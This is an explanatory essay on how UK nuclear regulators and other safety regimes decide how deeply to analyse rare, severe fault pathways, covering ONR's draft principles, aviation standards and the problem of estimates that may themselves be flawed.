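The hoist belongs in the top row, and its dose of 60 mSv exceeds the 20 mSv limit, so it enters the design basis. If it failed only once in 5,000 years, the limit would be 200 mSv and the operator could leave it out of the design basis. The flask doesn't appear in the table because its failure, at once in 250,000 years, is too rare, although its off-site dose is four times the highest limit in the last column.

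The rule for natural hazards is slightly different because engineers can't list earthquakes one by one. Instead, they choose an earthquake or flood so severe that a worse one occurs only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years, and design the plant to survive it. In the 2014 edition, the figure was 10,000 years.

The hoist now undergoes design basis analysis, the first of three kinds of fault analysis. It tests whether the safety measures would work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The engineers assume the worst single failure anywhere in those measures, the worst combination of equipment that the site's rules allow to be out for maintenance, and the worst permitted starting conditions. They also assume that ordinary equipment won't help. Suppose the pond has a switch that stops the hoist at a set height and a radiation monitor that cuts the hoist's power. If the engineers assume that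 the switch fails, the monitor still stops the hoist, and the worker receives 0.3 mSv.

Below a certain dose, ONR considers seeking further improvement a poor use of its inspectors' time. The 2014 edition set that level at 0.1 mSv for a person on site, so an inspector could have pressed the operator to improve on 0.3 mSv. The draft raises the level to 0.5 mSv, and inspectors should not seek further improvement below it, provided the estimate is credible. ONR also renamed the level from "Basic Safety Objective" to "Regulatory Focus Level". In the document accompanying the draft, ONR (2026) stresses that these levels are for deciding where inspectors spend their time and are not targets for operators. The legal duty to reduce the risk still applies to the worker's 0.3 mSv.

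The safety case must still justify the risk from the flask fault even when design basis analysis excludes it. ONR expects the safety case to show by other means, such as good engineering practice or probabilistic analysis, that the risks from excluded faults are ALARP.

### Probabilistic and severe accident analysis

Probabilistic safety analysis adds up the plant's total risk by combining the frequency of each initiating fault with the chances that pumps, alarms and people fail afterwards. It uses realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. ONR expects it for power reactors, complex designs, and plants whose risks might come close to its limits. One reason to do the analysis is to check that the risk is balanced across classes of accident. If one class contributes about a tenth or more of the total, the operator should identify, understand and justify it. The wording of the 2014 edition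 was stricter and called for a design in which no class contributed that much.

An operator needs to include a rare fault in the calculation only if the results might affect how the plant is designed or run, and it must justify any rule it uses to leave faults out. The flask probably belongs in the calculation, because the result could affect where the crane travels. But a pathway without an estimated frequency adds nothing to the total, so hidden corrosion, however dangerous, can't show up as a tenth of the risk until someone estimates its frequency.

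Severe accident analysis depends less on such numbers. ONR applies it to the most hazardous facilities, such as operating reactors and fuel stores, and to fault sequences that could give a person off site more than 100 mSv. The flask sequence reaches 400 mSv. ONR says operators should not dismiss such sequences on frequency grounds alone, so the estimate of once in 250,000 years, which took the flask out of the design basis, is not enough to exclude it from severe accident analysis.

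The engineers now start with a pond that is losing water and ask how quickly the fuel would heat up, how long people would have, and what they could do. They might add a pipe connection outside the building so fire crews could pump in water without entering. The connection would work whether the leak came from a dropped flask, an earthquake, or a corroded drain that nobody had listed. ONR observes in the draft that a wide range of initiating events tends to lead to a limited set of severe accident states. Measures against those states can therefore protect people from causes that the earlier search missed. One reason ONR gives for doing this analysis is that the other two may be wrong or incomplete.

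ONR revised the principles in 2014 after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The tsunami reached about 14 metres at the plant, whose owner had allowed for about six. More refined calculations for a six-metre wave would not have helped, but plans for losing power and cooling could have, regardless of the cause.

Severe accident analysis offers little help in preventing the first failure, and ONR does not think it proportionate for every site. Suppose a fault at a smaller facility is rarer than once in 100,000 years and would give someone off site a dose of 80 mSv. It is too rare for design basis analysis and usually too mild for severe accident analysis. The operator still has to show that the risk is ALARP, but how closely it studies the fault is largely a matter of judgement, so a neglected pathway could easily continue to get too little attention.

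For the worst outcomes, ONR also asks operators to demonstrate "practical elimination", which means showing that a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. A large release is one that would require off-site protective action with no limit on time or area. An early release is one that would reach people before such action could take effect. In the 2014 edition, ONR said that an operator could not claim practical elimination simply by meeting a probability target. In the draft, ONR asks for both probabilistic and deterministic arguments unless the release is physically impossible, but adds that demonstrating practical elimination may not be proportionate for every facility.

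So the pond's operator can't leave a dropped flask out of the analysis by quoting a low frequency for it. The operator could reroute the crane and fit a mechanical stop so that no flask travels over or near the water. That would be a better argument than any failure rate for a rope, and might cost less than the study needed to defend one.

### When the rare fault isn't so rare

The figure of once in 250,000 years was for a broken rope. The flask would also fall if the brake failed, the gearbox failed, the lifting beam cracked, or the driver released it by mistake. Suppose each of these is as rare as a broken rope. If the five faults are listed separately, each is below the cut-off and stays out of the design basis, but together they would drop a flask once in 50,000 years. That frequency belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the off-site limit is 100 mSv. The dose of 400 mSv exceeds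 that limit, so the flask needs full design basis analysis.

ONR lets operators group initiating events that rely on the same safety measures and add up their frequencies, but says they should not subdivide similar events to evade the requirements. This rule was already in the 2014 edition. If an analyst splits the crane's failure into five events, an inspector should be able to spot it, because the safety case lists all five and their frequencies can be added up. If the analyst thought only of the rope, the safety case will contain one entry and the inspector will have no subdivision to find. Similarly, published failure data for the delivery arm at the ammonia store covered only one of four causes.

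The missing causes affect what the law requires as well as what the operator studies. Suppose a second, independent hoisting system would prevent nine drops in ten over the pond's remaining 40 years, and an accident would do £5 billion of harm. If the operator counts only the rope, the system would prevent 0.9 × 0.000004 × 40 = 0.000144 accidents, a benefit worth £720,000. If the operator counts all five causes, the benefit is £3.6 million. A £6 million system would therefore cost about eight times its benefit on the first estimate and less than twice its benefit on the second.

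British law sets no single ratio for gross disproportion. In the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested to the Sizewell B inquiry that the factor might range from two for low risks to the public to ten for high ones. An operator with the first estimate could make a respectable argument against buying the system, but would struggle to do so with the second. The equipment cost and the harm from the accident are the same in both cases, and only the depth of the analysis differs.

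Even a complete list leaves the frequencies uncertain. After the teams at the ammonia store had agreed on the length of a pipe and its hours of use, their estimates of how often it would rupture still differed by a factor of six. Multiplying the rope's estimated frequency by six would be enough to put it above the cut-off. ONR sets the cut-off at "about" once in 100,000 years and expects operators to test how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions, but it asks for a best estimate at this step. For a serious fault that nobody has studied closely, comparing the upper end of the plausible range with the cut-off seems safer, because otherwise a rough first estimate could rule out the analysis needed to improve it.

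ONR also expects operators to justify the hazards and combinations of hazards they screen out, and their rules for dropping rare faults from the probabilistic analysis. Combinations need particular care because one event can make another more likely. An earthquake that cracks the pond may also cut the power to the pumps, so multiplying the normal rates of the two failures would make the combination look far too rare, much as happened with the shared float at the chemical works.

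A pathway is not neglected, in the sense used here, if the operator excluded it for stated and sound reasons, so an operator who followed the principles perfectly would have no neglected pathways among those it had found. But someone has to read those reasons, and ONR's inspectors sample a safety case instead of checking all of it. They choose their samples partly by the operator's estimates of risk. They also consider novelty and uncertainty, which should bring them to some of the thinly analysed entries. British operators usually carry out a periodic safety review every ten years, which is another chance to reopen an old exclusion, for instance because the plant has aged.

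### Bounding analysis

No operator could analyse every possible leak from the pond. Bounding analysis lets one severe case stand for a group of milder ones. If people outside the site fence would be safe after the pond floor cracked, they would also be safe after a valve dripped. American regulators relied on this method for pipe breaks before Three Mile Island.

Modelling the worst outcome that is physically possible can be the easiest way to deal with neglected pathways. The chemical works' emergency planners modelled the loss of all 200 cubic metres in the tank. Because a tank can't lose more than it holds, the result is an upper limit on the consequences of every leak from it, including leaks from causes no one has thought of.

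Grouping faults is also easy to misuse. Suppose the pond has 30 pipes, each of which leaks once in 1,000 years, so that some pipe leaks about every 33 years. The operator groups these leaks with the cracked floor, which happens once in 50,000 years, and uses the cracked floor to represent the whole group. If the operator also uses the cracked floor's frequency for the group, it understates how often leaks occur by a factor of about 1,500. ONR prevents this by requiring the group's frequency to be the sum of its members' frequencies.

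The summed frequency makes it look as if a 400 mSv accident will happen every 33 years, which no inspector would accept. The operator therefore has to move the pipe leaks into a separate group and work out their actual consequences. When done honestly, bounding forces closer analysis wherever the bound is too pessimistic to be useful. ONR asks for enough groups to represent the plant adequately while keeping the work manageable.

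A subtler mistake is to pick a case that is worst in only one respect. A cracked floor loses water fastest, but it also sets off every alarm. A slow leak on a holiday weekend might set off none until the water was low. For Three Mile Island, a large pipe break was the worst case for water loss but not for operator confusion. The 2014 edition had the most onerous fault represent the group, which assumes that one fault is the most onerous in every way. The draft differs slightly in saying that the modelling should bound all the faults in the group, which could require an artificial case that combines the fast leak's water loss with the slow leak's late alarm.

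The operator must also know roughly which faults belong in the group. The claim that the cracked floor is worse than anything else that could happen to the pond covers even faults nobody has found. This does little harm where a physical limit supports the claim, as with the contents of the tank. Without such a limit, the claim is only as reliable as the earlier search for faults.

### Aviation and the international nuclear standard

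Aircraft makers grade their analysis by severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the method in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The manufacturer first takes each function of the aircraft, asks what would happen if it failed, and assigns the failure to a class. The class then determines both how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer has to demonstrate it:

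| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | Review of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Often a qualitative argument or the service record of a similar system |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |
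| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers; no single failure may cause it |

For a grave failure that people believe to be rare, this is stricter than ONR's screening. The pond's operator could use an estimated frequency to take the flask out of design basis analysis. An aircraft maker can't use rarity to avoid analysing a catastrophic failure, since rarity is what the analysis has to prove. The ban on single failures also applies however reliable the part is said to be, so an optimistic failure rate gains the manufacturer nothing there. (ONR's severe accident analysis makes up part of the difference, because it sets frequency aside too.)

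Basing the depth of analysis on an initial severity rating is a weakness because engineers assign that rating before they have looked closely. If the rating is too low, the analysis will be shallow and unlikely to reveal the error, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Regulators based the limit for catastrophic failures on the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Perhaps a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of that rate, one per billion hours, however familiar the condition was. The shares add up to the intended total only if the manufacturer's list of conditions is complete, because the calculation includes no allowance for missing ones.

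In 2024 the FAA also tightened its rules on latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise reduce how long they can stay hidden. The hole in the chemical tank's overflow pipe would be a latent failure, and a separate rule requiring engineers to look for such failures seems a sensible addition.

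*Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (GSR Part 4, revised in 2016), a standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the graded approach as its first requirement. Britain helps to write IAEA standards and has undertaken to follow them. Under the graded approach, the scope and detail of an assessment should match the size of the possible radiation risks. To judge that size, operators must consider very improbable events with grave consequences as well as normal operation and ordinary accidents. They also consider how mature and complex the facility is. A proven design with a long operating record can justify less analysis than a new one.

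Maturity is a reasonable factor, but a long operating record can mislead, as the Nimrod's did. The IAEA provides a partial remedy by requiring operators to reconsider the grading as they learn more about the risks during the assessment. If initial study shows that a pathway is worse than expected, it should be studied further. This answers the main objection to both the aviation classes and ONR's screening, which is that people set the depth when they know least, but it only works if someone does the initial study.

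### The 2026 reset

The draft principles are part of a wider attempt to speed up British nuclear regulation. In February 2025 the government announced an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) recounts that the taskforce reported that November, called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations for building nuclear projects sooner and at lower cost. The government accepted all of them in March 2026. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article by ONR in Innovation News Network, says the taskforce's central finding was that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Safety cases had grown longer and more complicated, and regulators sometimes duplicated one another's work.

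ONR's response includes a simpler guide to safety cases, issued in June, which merges two older ones. The draft principles are also shorter, at about 120 pages, down from 225. ONR used AI, under human supervision, to help draft them, and combined many specialised principles into a few general ones. Mike Finnerty, its chief executive, told the Chancellor in September that the regulator would concentrate its effort where it did the most good, according to World Nuclear News.

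ONR argues that time is limited and that much of it currently goes to small risks. It justifies the higher dose levels partly by the doses that people could receive around real nuclear sites and by how accurately those doses can be measured. It also argues that better monitoring and analysis let engineers understand a plant with fewer pessimistic assumptions. An engineer who spends less time on a fault that could give someone 0.05 mSv has more time for the flask. A short safety case is also easier to check, since a reader is more likely to notice a missing pathway in 50 pages than in 5,000. The Nimrod's open hazards were easy to see in documents that the independent adviser had not read.

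Shortening could also do harm. An operator that wants a thinner safety case can cut repetition from its well-studied pathways, but it takes no work to leave the thin entries as they are. Under the draft, inspectors look for proportion, and a brief entry for a neglected pathway may look proportionate. The higher dose levels seem unlikely to be the problem. The operator compares them with the dose that a fault could cause when it searches for faults, so a fault that could kill someone stays on the list unless the operator has badly misjudged it. Inspectors also compare the levels with the dose that remains when the safety measures work. A grave fault can fall below the level in that second comparison, but only after the operator has analysed it. The greater danger is that "proportionate" comes to mean "shorter" in general, including for pathways whose risk nobody knows.

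Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex criticise the reforms more broadly. In a policy brief excerpted in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government's programme rests on assumption and plays down safety risks. They suspect it is partly motivated by the cost of maintaining Britain's ability to build nuclear submarines. Nuclear-news is a campaigning site, and the criticism concerns government policy more than ONR's rules on fault analysis. The draft keeps the 2014 edition's main protections for rare and severe faults. Operators must still justify exclusions, may not split events to get under the cut-off, and may not dismiss a severe accident because it is improbable.

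Nobody yet knows whether operators will use the time they save to analyse pathways they had neglected. ONR could find out by asking each operator at its next periodic review which analyses it has shortened and which it has deepened. The numbers may also change again, because ONR intends to update its risk framework after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

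## Weighing probability against consequence when the probability is uncertain

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is the simplest way to compare a common accident with a rare disaster. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one that kills 10,000. Both have an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, so an operator who ranked pathways by expected loss alone would give them equal priority.

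That ranking leaves out harm to survivors, which people reasonably care about. An accident that kills 10,000 people at once could also empty a town and overwhelm its hospitals. The first probability is also easier to check than the second. With 500 plants of the first kind, the accident would happen about every two years, and engineers would soon notice if the estimate were badly wrong. But with 500 of the second kind, it would happen only about once in 2,000 years, so people have to trust the analysis.

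### Risk Indicators 8 and 9

In its draft principles, ONR compares the frequency of accidents at a nuclear facility with the radiation dose they could give a person off the site. This comparison, Risk Indicator 8, has two levels for each range of doses. ONR regards a risk above the basic safety level as unacceptable, and its inspectors don't press for improvements when the risk is below the Regulatory Focus Level.

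| Dose to a person off site | Basic safety level | Regulatory Focus Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | Once a year | Once in 100 years |
| 1 to 10 mSv | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 10 to 100 mSv | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| More than 1,000 mSv | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

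Whenever the dose rises tenfold, the frequency has to fall tenfold, so the steps follow expected loss. The last row has no upper limit. This makes sense for one person, because a dose of several thousand mSv received at once is often fatal, and the harm to that person can't get worse than death.

Leaving out a cause can move a pathway's estimated frequency from above a regulatory level to below it. Suppose every dropped flask at the storage pond gives someone off site a dose of 400 mSv, and nothing else at the pond could give that dose. If the operator counts only drops caused by a broken rope, the estimated frequency is below the Regulatory Focus Level for that dose and the inspector stops asking for improvements, even though the frequency from all five causes is twice that level.

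Risk Indicator 8 gives the same result whether the site borders an empty moor or a town, because it concerns the dose to one person. Risk Indicator 9 covers accidents that kill 100 people or more, including later deaths from radiation. The basic safety level for the combined risk of all such accidents at a site is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the Regulatory Focus Level is 1 in 10 million a year.

If the two plants were nuclear sites, the one that might kill 10,000 people would fall between these levels, so ONR could tolerate the risk if the operator had reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The accident that kills ten is too small for Indicator 9, but ONR also has a basic safety level of 1 in 10,000 a year for any individual's risk of dying in an accident. If the same ten people would die whenever the accident happened, each faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that level. ONR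 would therefore be stricter about the smaller accident. This makes some sense, because expected loss ignores how heavily a risk falls on particular people.

Indicator 9 has no further steps above 100 deaths, so the same limit applies to an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 100,000. ONR separately demands that large releases be practically eliminated, which covers part of that gap.

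HSE (1992) traces the British approach to Sir Frank Layfield, who recommended guidelines on tolerable individual and social risk in his 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry. ONR's consultation document does not list Indicators 8 and 9 among the revised numbers, but they could still change. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the taskforce's report, recommends that the government, instead of individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government promised an expert panel on the question in a statement to the UK Parliament. The panel's deadline is June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

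### Should large accidents count for more?

*HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions*, an older HSE guidance note for inspectors of chemical works and other major industrial sites, treats an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE extends this limit into a line on a graph of frequency against deaths, where the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles. Both example plants fall exactly on the line, since 50 deaths once in 5,000 years also comes to an average of 0.01 deaths a year.

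HSE based the line on a political judgement about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had decided that the risk there, after improvements, was just tolerable. At 100 deaths, the line allows one accident in 10,000 years, ten times the frequency in ONR's basic safety level for nuclear sites.

Some regulators use a steeper line. As Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* explains, a steep line builds in extra aversion to accidents with many deaths and favours designs that can't produce them. The Netherlands has used a guideline under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less frequent. If such a line allowed an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years, it would allow one with 10,000 deaths only once in a billion years. The second plant would exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000, although its expected loss is the same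 as the first plant's.

HSE gives reasons why large accidents concern the public. People find the risks hard to judge, those who bear them may not be those who benefit, and children may be among the victims. A disaster can also destroy trust in the operator, the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were good and the accident was very unlikely. HSE therefore tells inspectors to give more weight to the consequences of accidents such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

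The objection is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with 9,999 others. Suppose the same money could either halve the risk at the first plant or cut the risk at the second by a tenth. The first option prevents five deaths in 1,000 years on average and the second prevents one. A regulator with a strong enough aversion to large accidents would choose the second, and more people would die as a result.

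Even HSE's gentler line can strangely reject a site with a lower expected loss than one it accepts. A site whose possible accidents range from one death to 10,000, with frequencies that follow the line throughout, just meets the limit and has an expected loss of about 0.1 deaths a year. Another site can have only one accident, which would kill 100 people once in 5,000 years. Its expected loss is 0.02 deaths a year, a fifth as much, but it breaks the limit because the line allows 100 deaths only once in 10,000 years.

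Lost trust and abandoned towns are real harms, and an operator can estimate them and add them to the deaths. That seems better than giving each death in a large accident more weight, because a reader can see and dispute what the operator has counted.

Neither method helps when the frequency is uncertain. HSE accepts that frequency estimates may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but its "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" lines are only a factor of 100 apart. The engineers at the chemical works have no frequency estimate for corrosion.

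### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose an engineer at the works has an afternoon to study the corrosion. She concludes that the tank wall has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of splitting in the coming year. Her manager has to decide how likely a split really is.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that he shouldn't simply adopt her figure. It is the probability of a split if her analysis is sound, and no analysis can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. The manager needs to consider both possibilities:

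P(harm) = P(harm | analysis sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | analysis flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the manager thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the wall has a 1 in 100 chance of splitting this year. Then:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The result is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the engineer's figure. Ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. If she refined her calculation and reduced her figure to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000. In Ord and colleagues' example, the report gives 1 in a billion and both other probabilities are 1 in 1,000, so the total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

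The chance of a flaw presumably depends on how much work and checking went into the analysis. With the other two numbers unchanged, it makes a large difference:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Resulting chance of a split this year | Compared with the engineer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 times |
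| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 times |

A figure of 1 in 10 doesn't seem harsh for an afternoon's work that nobody has checked. The manager would then have no good reason to treat the pathway as a one-in-a-million risk, since its low estimate would mostly reflect how little he knew.

The adjusted figure describes the manager's uncertainty, not the condition of the steel, which is either thinning dangerously or not. Suppose a company has 1,000 failure pathways, each with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is seriously flawed. On average, one estimate is badly wrong, and that pathway's real risk is 1 in 100 a year. It contributes about nine-tenths of the company's total risk, but nobody knows which pathway it is. Raising all 1,000 estimates elevenfold would give the right total but wouldn't help anyone find it.

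Ord and colleagues argue that if a very low risk estimate is wrong, the real risk is probably higher, because almost any other value would be higher. The same reasoning suggests that a very high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The ammonia team that expected a delivery arm to fail once in 500 years might have come closer to the other teams' estimates if it had allowed for its own mistakes.

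### How analyses go wrong

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, as in ONR's design basis analysis. Ord and colleagues say this is not enough, because the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate may also be wrong. For example, an engineer could assume that a steel wall rusts twice as fast as the records suggest. This would help if the recorded rate were a little too low. It wouldn't help if her model had the whole wall thinning evenly when water was cutting a few deep pits, or if she had confused millimetres with inches.

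Ord and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody then knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

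Measured error rates are easier to find for scientific papers and hospitals than for safety cases. Ord and colleagues report one estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more careful, and think a mistake in 1 in 1,000 simple calculations is plausible. These comparisons are rough, since retractions in cell biology are weak evidence about errors in corrosion analysis.

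The ammonia benchmark is closer to the chemical works and less encouraging. The highest estimate of the delivery arm's failure rate was 14,000 times the lowest, so at least one team must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100.

The most detailed example in *Probing the Improbable* concerns particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is about 1.5 million times the calculated limit on the risk.

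In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. But their corrected calculation gave a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which matters when choosing a value for P(harm | analysis flawed).

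The same problem is more extreme for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a study of the collider's safety, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a 1 in 10 billion chance of disaster, the total probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹⁴, and the 10⁻⁴⁰ would make no practical difference to it.

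Mangano's written study with Steven Giddings gave no probability and used several arguments, an approach that Ord and colleagues praise. The main fear was that the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Giddings and Mangano argued first that any black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth stopped without harm. If that were also wrong, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

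A second opinion could do the same for the tank. If a separate, fully independent analysis also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 1,000,000. The chance of a split would fall from 11 in 1,000,000 to almost exactly 1 in 1,000,000. If a tenth of the flaws in the first analysis also appeared in the second, for instance because both engineers relied on the same survey of the wall, the chance of a split would still fall to about 2 in 1,000,000. If every flaw in the first analysis also appeared in the second, the second would give no benefit, just as the tank's gauge and alarm gave no protection against a stuck float.

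### Guessing the chance of a flaw

The manager had to guess the chance of a flaw, and he had even less basis for guessing what would happen if there was one. His answer ranged from 2 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 depending on the first guess alone. Such a calculation may be no better than the engineer's original estimate.

The second guess deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Even if the analysis were worthless, the manager would still know something about how often tanks fail. Suppose industry records show that similar tanks split about once in 50,000 years. If he uses that figure in place of 1 in 100 and keeps the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total is only 2% above the engineer's estimate. The elevenfold increase came almost entirely from assuming that a flawed analysis would mean the tank was very dangerous. However, the industry figure is an average, and most of those tanks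 may not have had water behind their insulation for years. For a pathway without any comparable record, the manager has no such figure to use.

Taking the engineer's figure at face value is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of a flaw is zero or that a flaw would make no difference. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that probabilities in risk management often rest on experts' rough judgements, but that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with them, because doing nothing is also a choice.

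It can be easier to work backwards from an acceptable risk, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the chance that the safety argument was flawed were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had given good reasons for such a low value, though a critic could reply that a higher value was also unsupported.

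For the tank, the manager might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a split each year. If the chance would be 1 in 100 were the analysis flawed, he needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the analysis is sound. He probably knows that an analysis done in an afternoon and never checked doesn't deserve that much confidence, even if he doesn't know whether the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10 or 1 in 50.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety estimates at face value, the estimate in their example would still rise from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. The same calculation only doubles the engineer's estimate for the tank, to 2 in 1,000,000 (nine-tenths of her figure plus a tenth of the adjusted one). The argument changes an estimate most when that estimate is extremely low.

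### Well-studied pathways have flaws too

The overfilling analysis at the chemical works was twenty years old and wrong by a factor of a hundred. Specialists made the collider argument. A manager who increased only the estimates for neglected pathways would be treating the other estimates as flawless, and might well draw attention away from the larger risk.

A long analysis can be less reliable than a short one because it has more steps to get wrong. For example, few people would doubt the short argument that the tank can't lose more than it holds. So the manager should find out whether anyone independent has checked the analysis, and whether anyone has compared its predictions with what happened, rather than count pages or hours.

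Well-studied pathways often have an advantage in that comparison. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a prediction about disasters against smaller, more common events. The works receives deliveries all year, so the engineers can count how often the gauge sticks and compare that with the rate they assumed, once in ten years. They can't make the same check for corrosion, because nobody has looked at the wall. The lack of a check is a better reason to distrust the low estimate than the shortness of the study.

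Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of a serious flaw in a safety case falls as the analysis gets deeper. Without that information, the formula supports more checking of neglected pathways when a modest effort would remove a lot of doubt, but it gives no general ratio between the risks of neglected and well-studied pathways.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If a low probability never counts as proof of safety, someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose a letter arrives at the chemical works claiming that a leak from the tank could start a chain reaction that kills all eight billion people. The engineers think this is nonsense and put the chance at 1 in 10 billion a year, but the expected loss is still 0.8 deaths a year. An overfill that happens once a century and kills two people has an expected loss of 0.02 deaths a year, so by that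 measure the letter would deserve forty times as much attention.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The mugger can always promise a larger reward, just as the letter writer could add all future generations to the death toll.

Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but since nobody knows of any way it could, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel out. The letter to the chemical works fails for the same reason unless its author can describe how the chain reaction would work.

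HSE's rule for precaution sets a similar threshold. Inspectors should take a precautionary approach to a serious harm, even an unlikely one, if there is evidence for it or a "plausible causal hypothesis", and if the science is too uncertain to justify rejecting a safety measure because of its cost. Corrosion easily meets this test, since water rusts steel and a fitter has reported damp insulation.

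*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It answers the Pascal's mugging objection partly by considering who is raising the concern. It adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply may be fair for AI as a whole, but a safety case has to deal with individual pathways, some of which may have very low estimated probabilities.

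These replies rule out the pencil and the letter more convincingly than they rule out the cases in between. Physicists could write down a mechanism for strange matter, though they had never seen it. Someone has to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and a neglected pathway may seem implausible only because nobody has worked out its steps. Dismissing a pathway as implausible therefore requires some minimum of analysis, which a chemist could probably provide for the letter in an hour.

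Most industrial hazards also have a physical limit on the harm they can do. The tank can poison only the people its vapour could reach, so the engineers can't keep raising the corrosion pathway's estimated death toll as the mugger raises his promise. The objection is harder to answer for hazards without a clear upper limit.

### Concentrating on the hazard

ONR makes an exception to the graded approach when hazards are high and risks are uncertain. The exception also applies to its inspectors, who may then "concentrate primarily on the hazard". An inspector can set aside the argument over whether a flask falls once in 250,000 years and ask what the operator could do about the 400 mSv dose.

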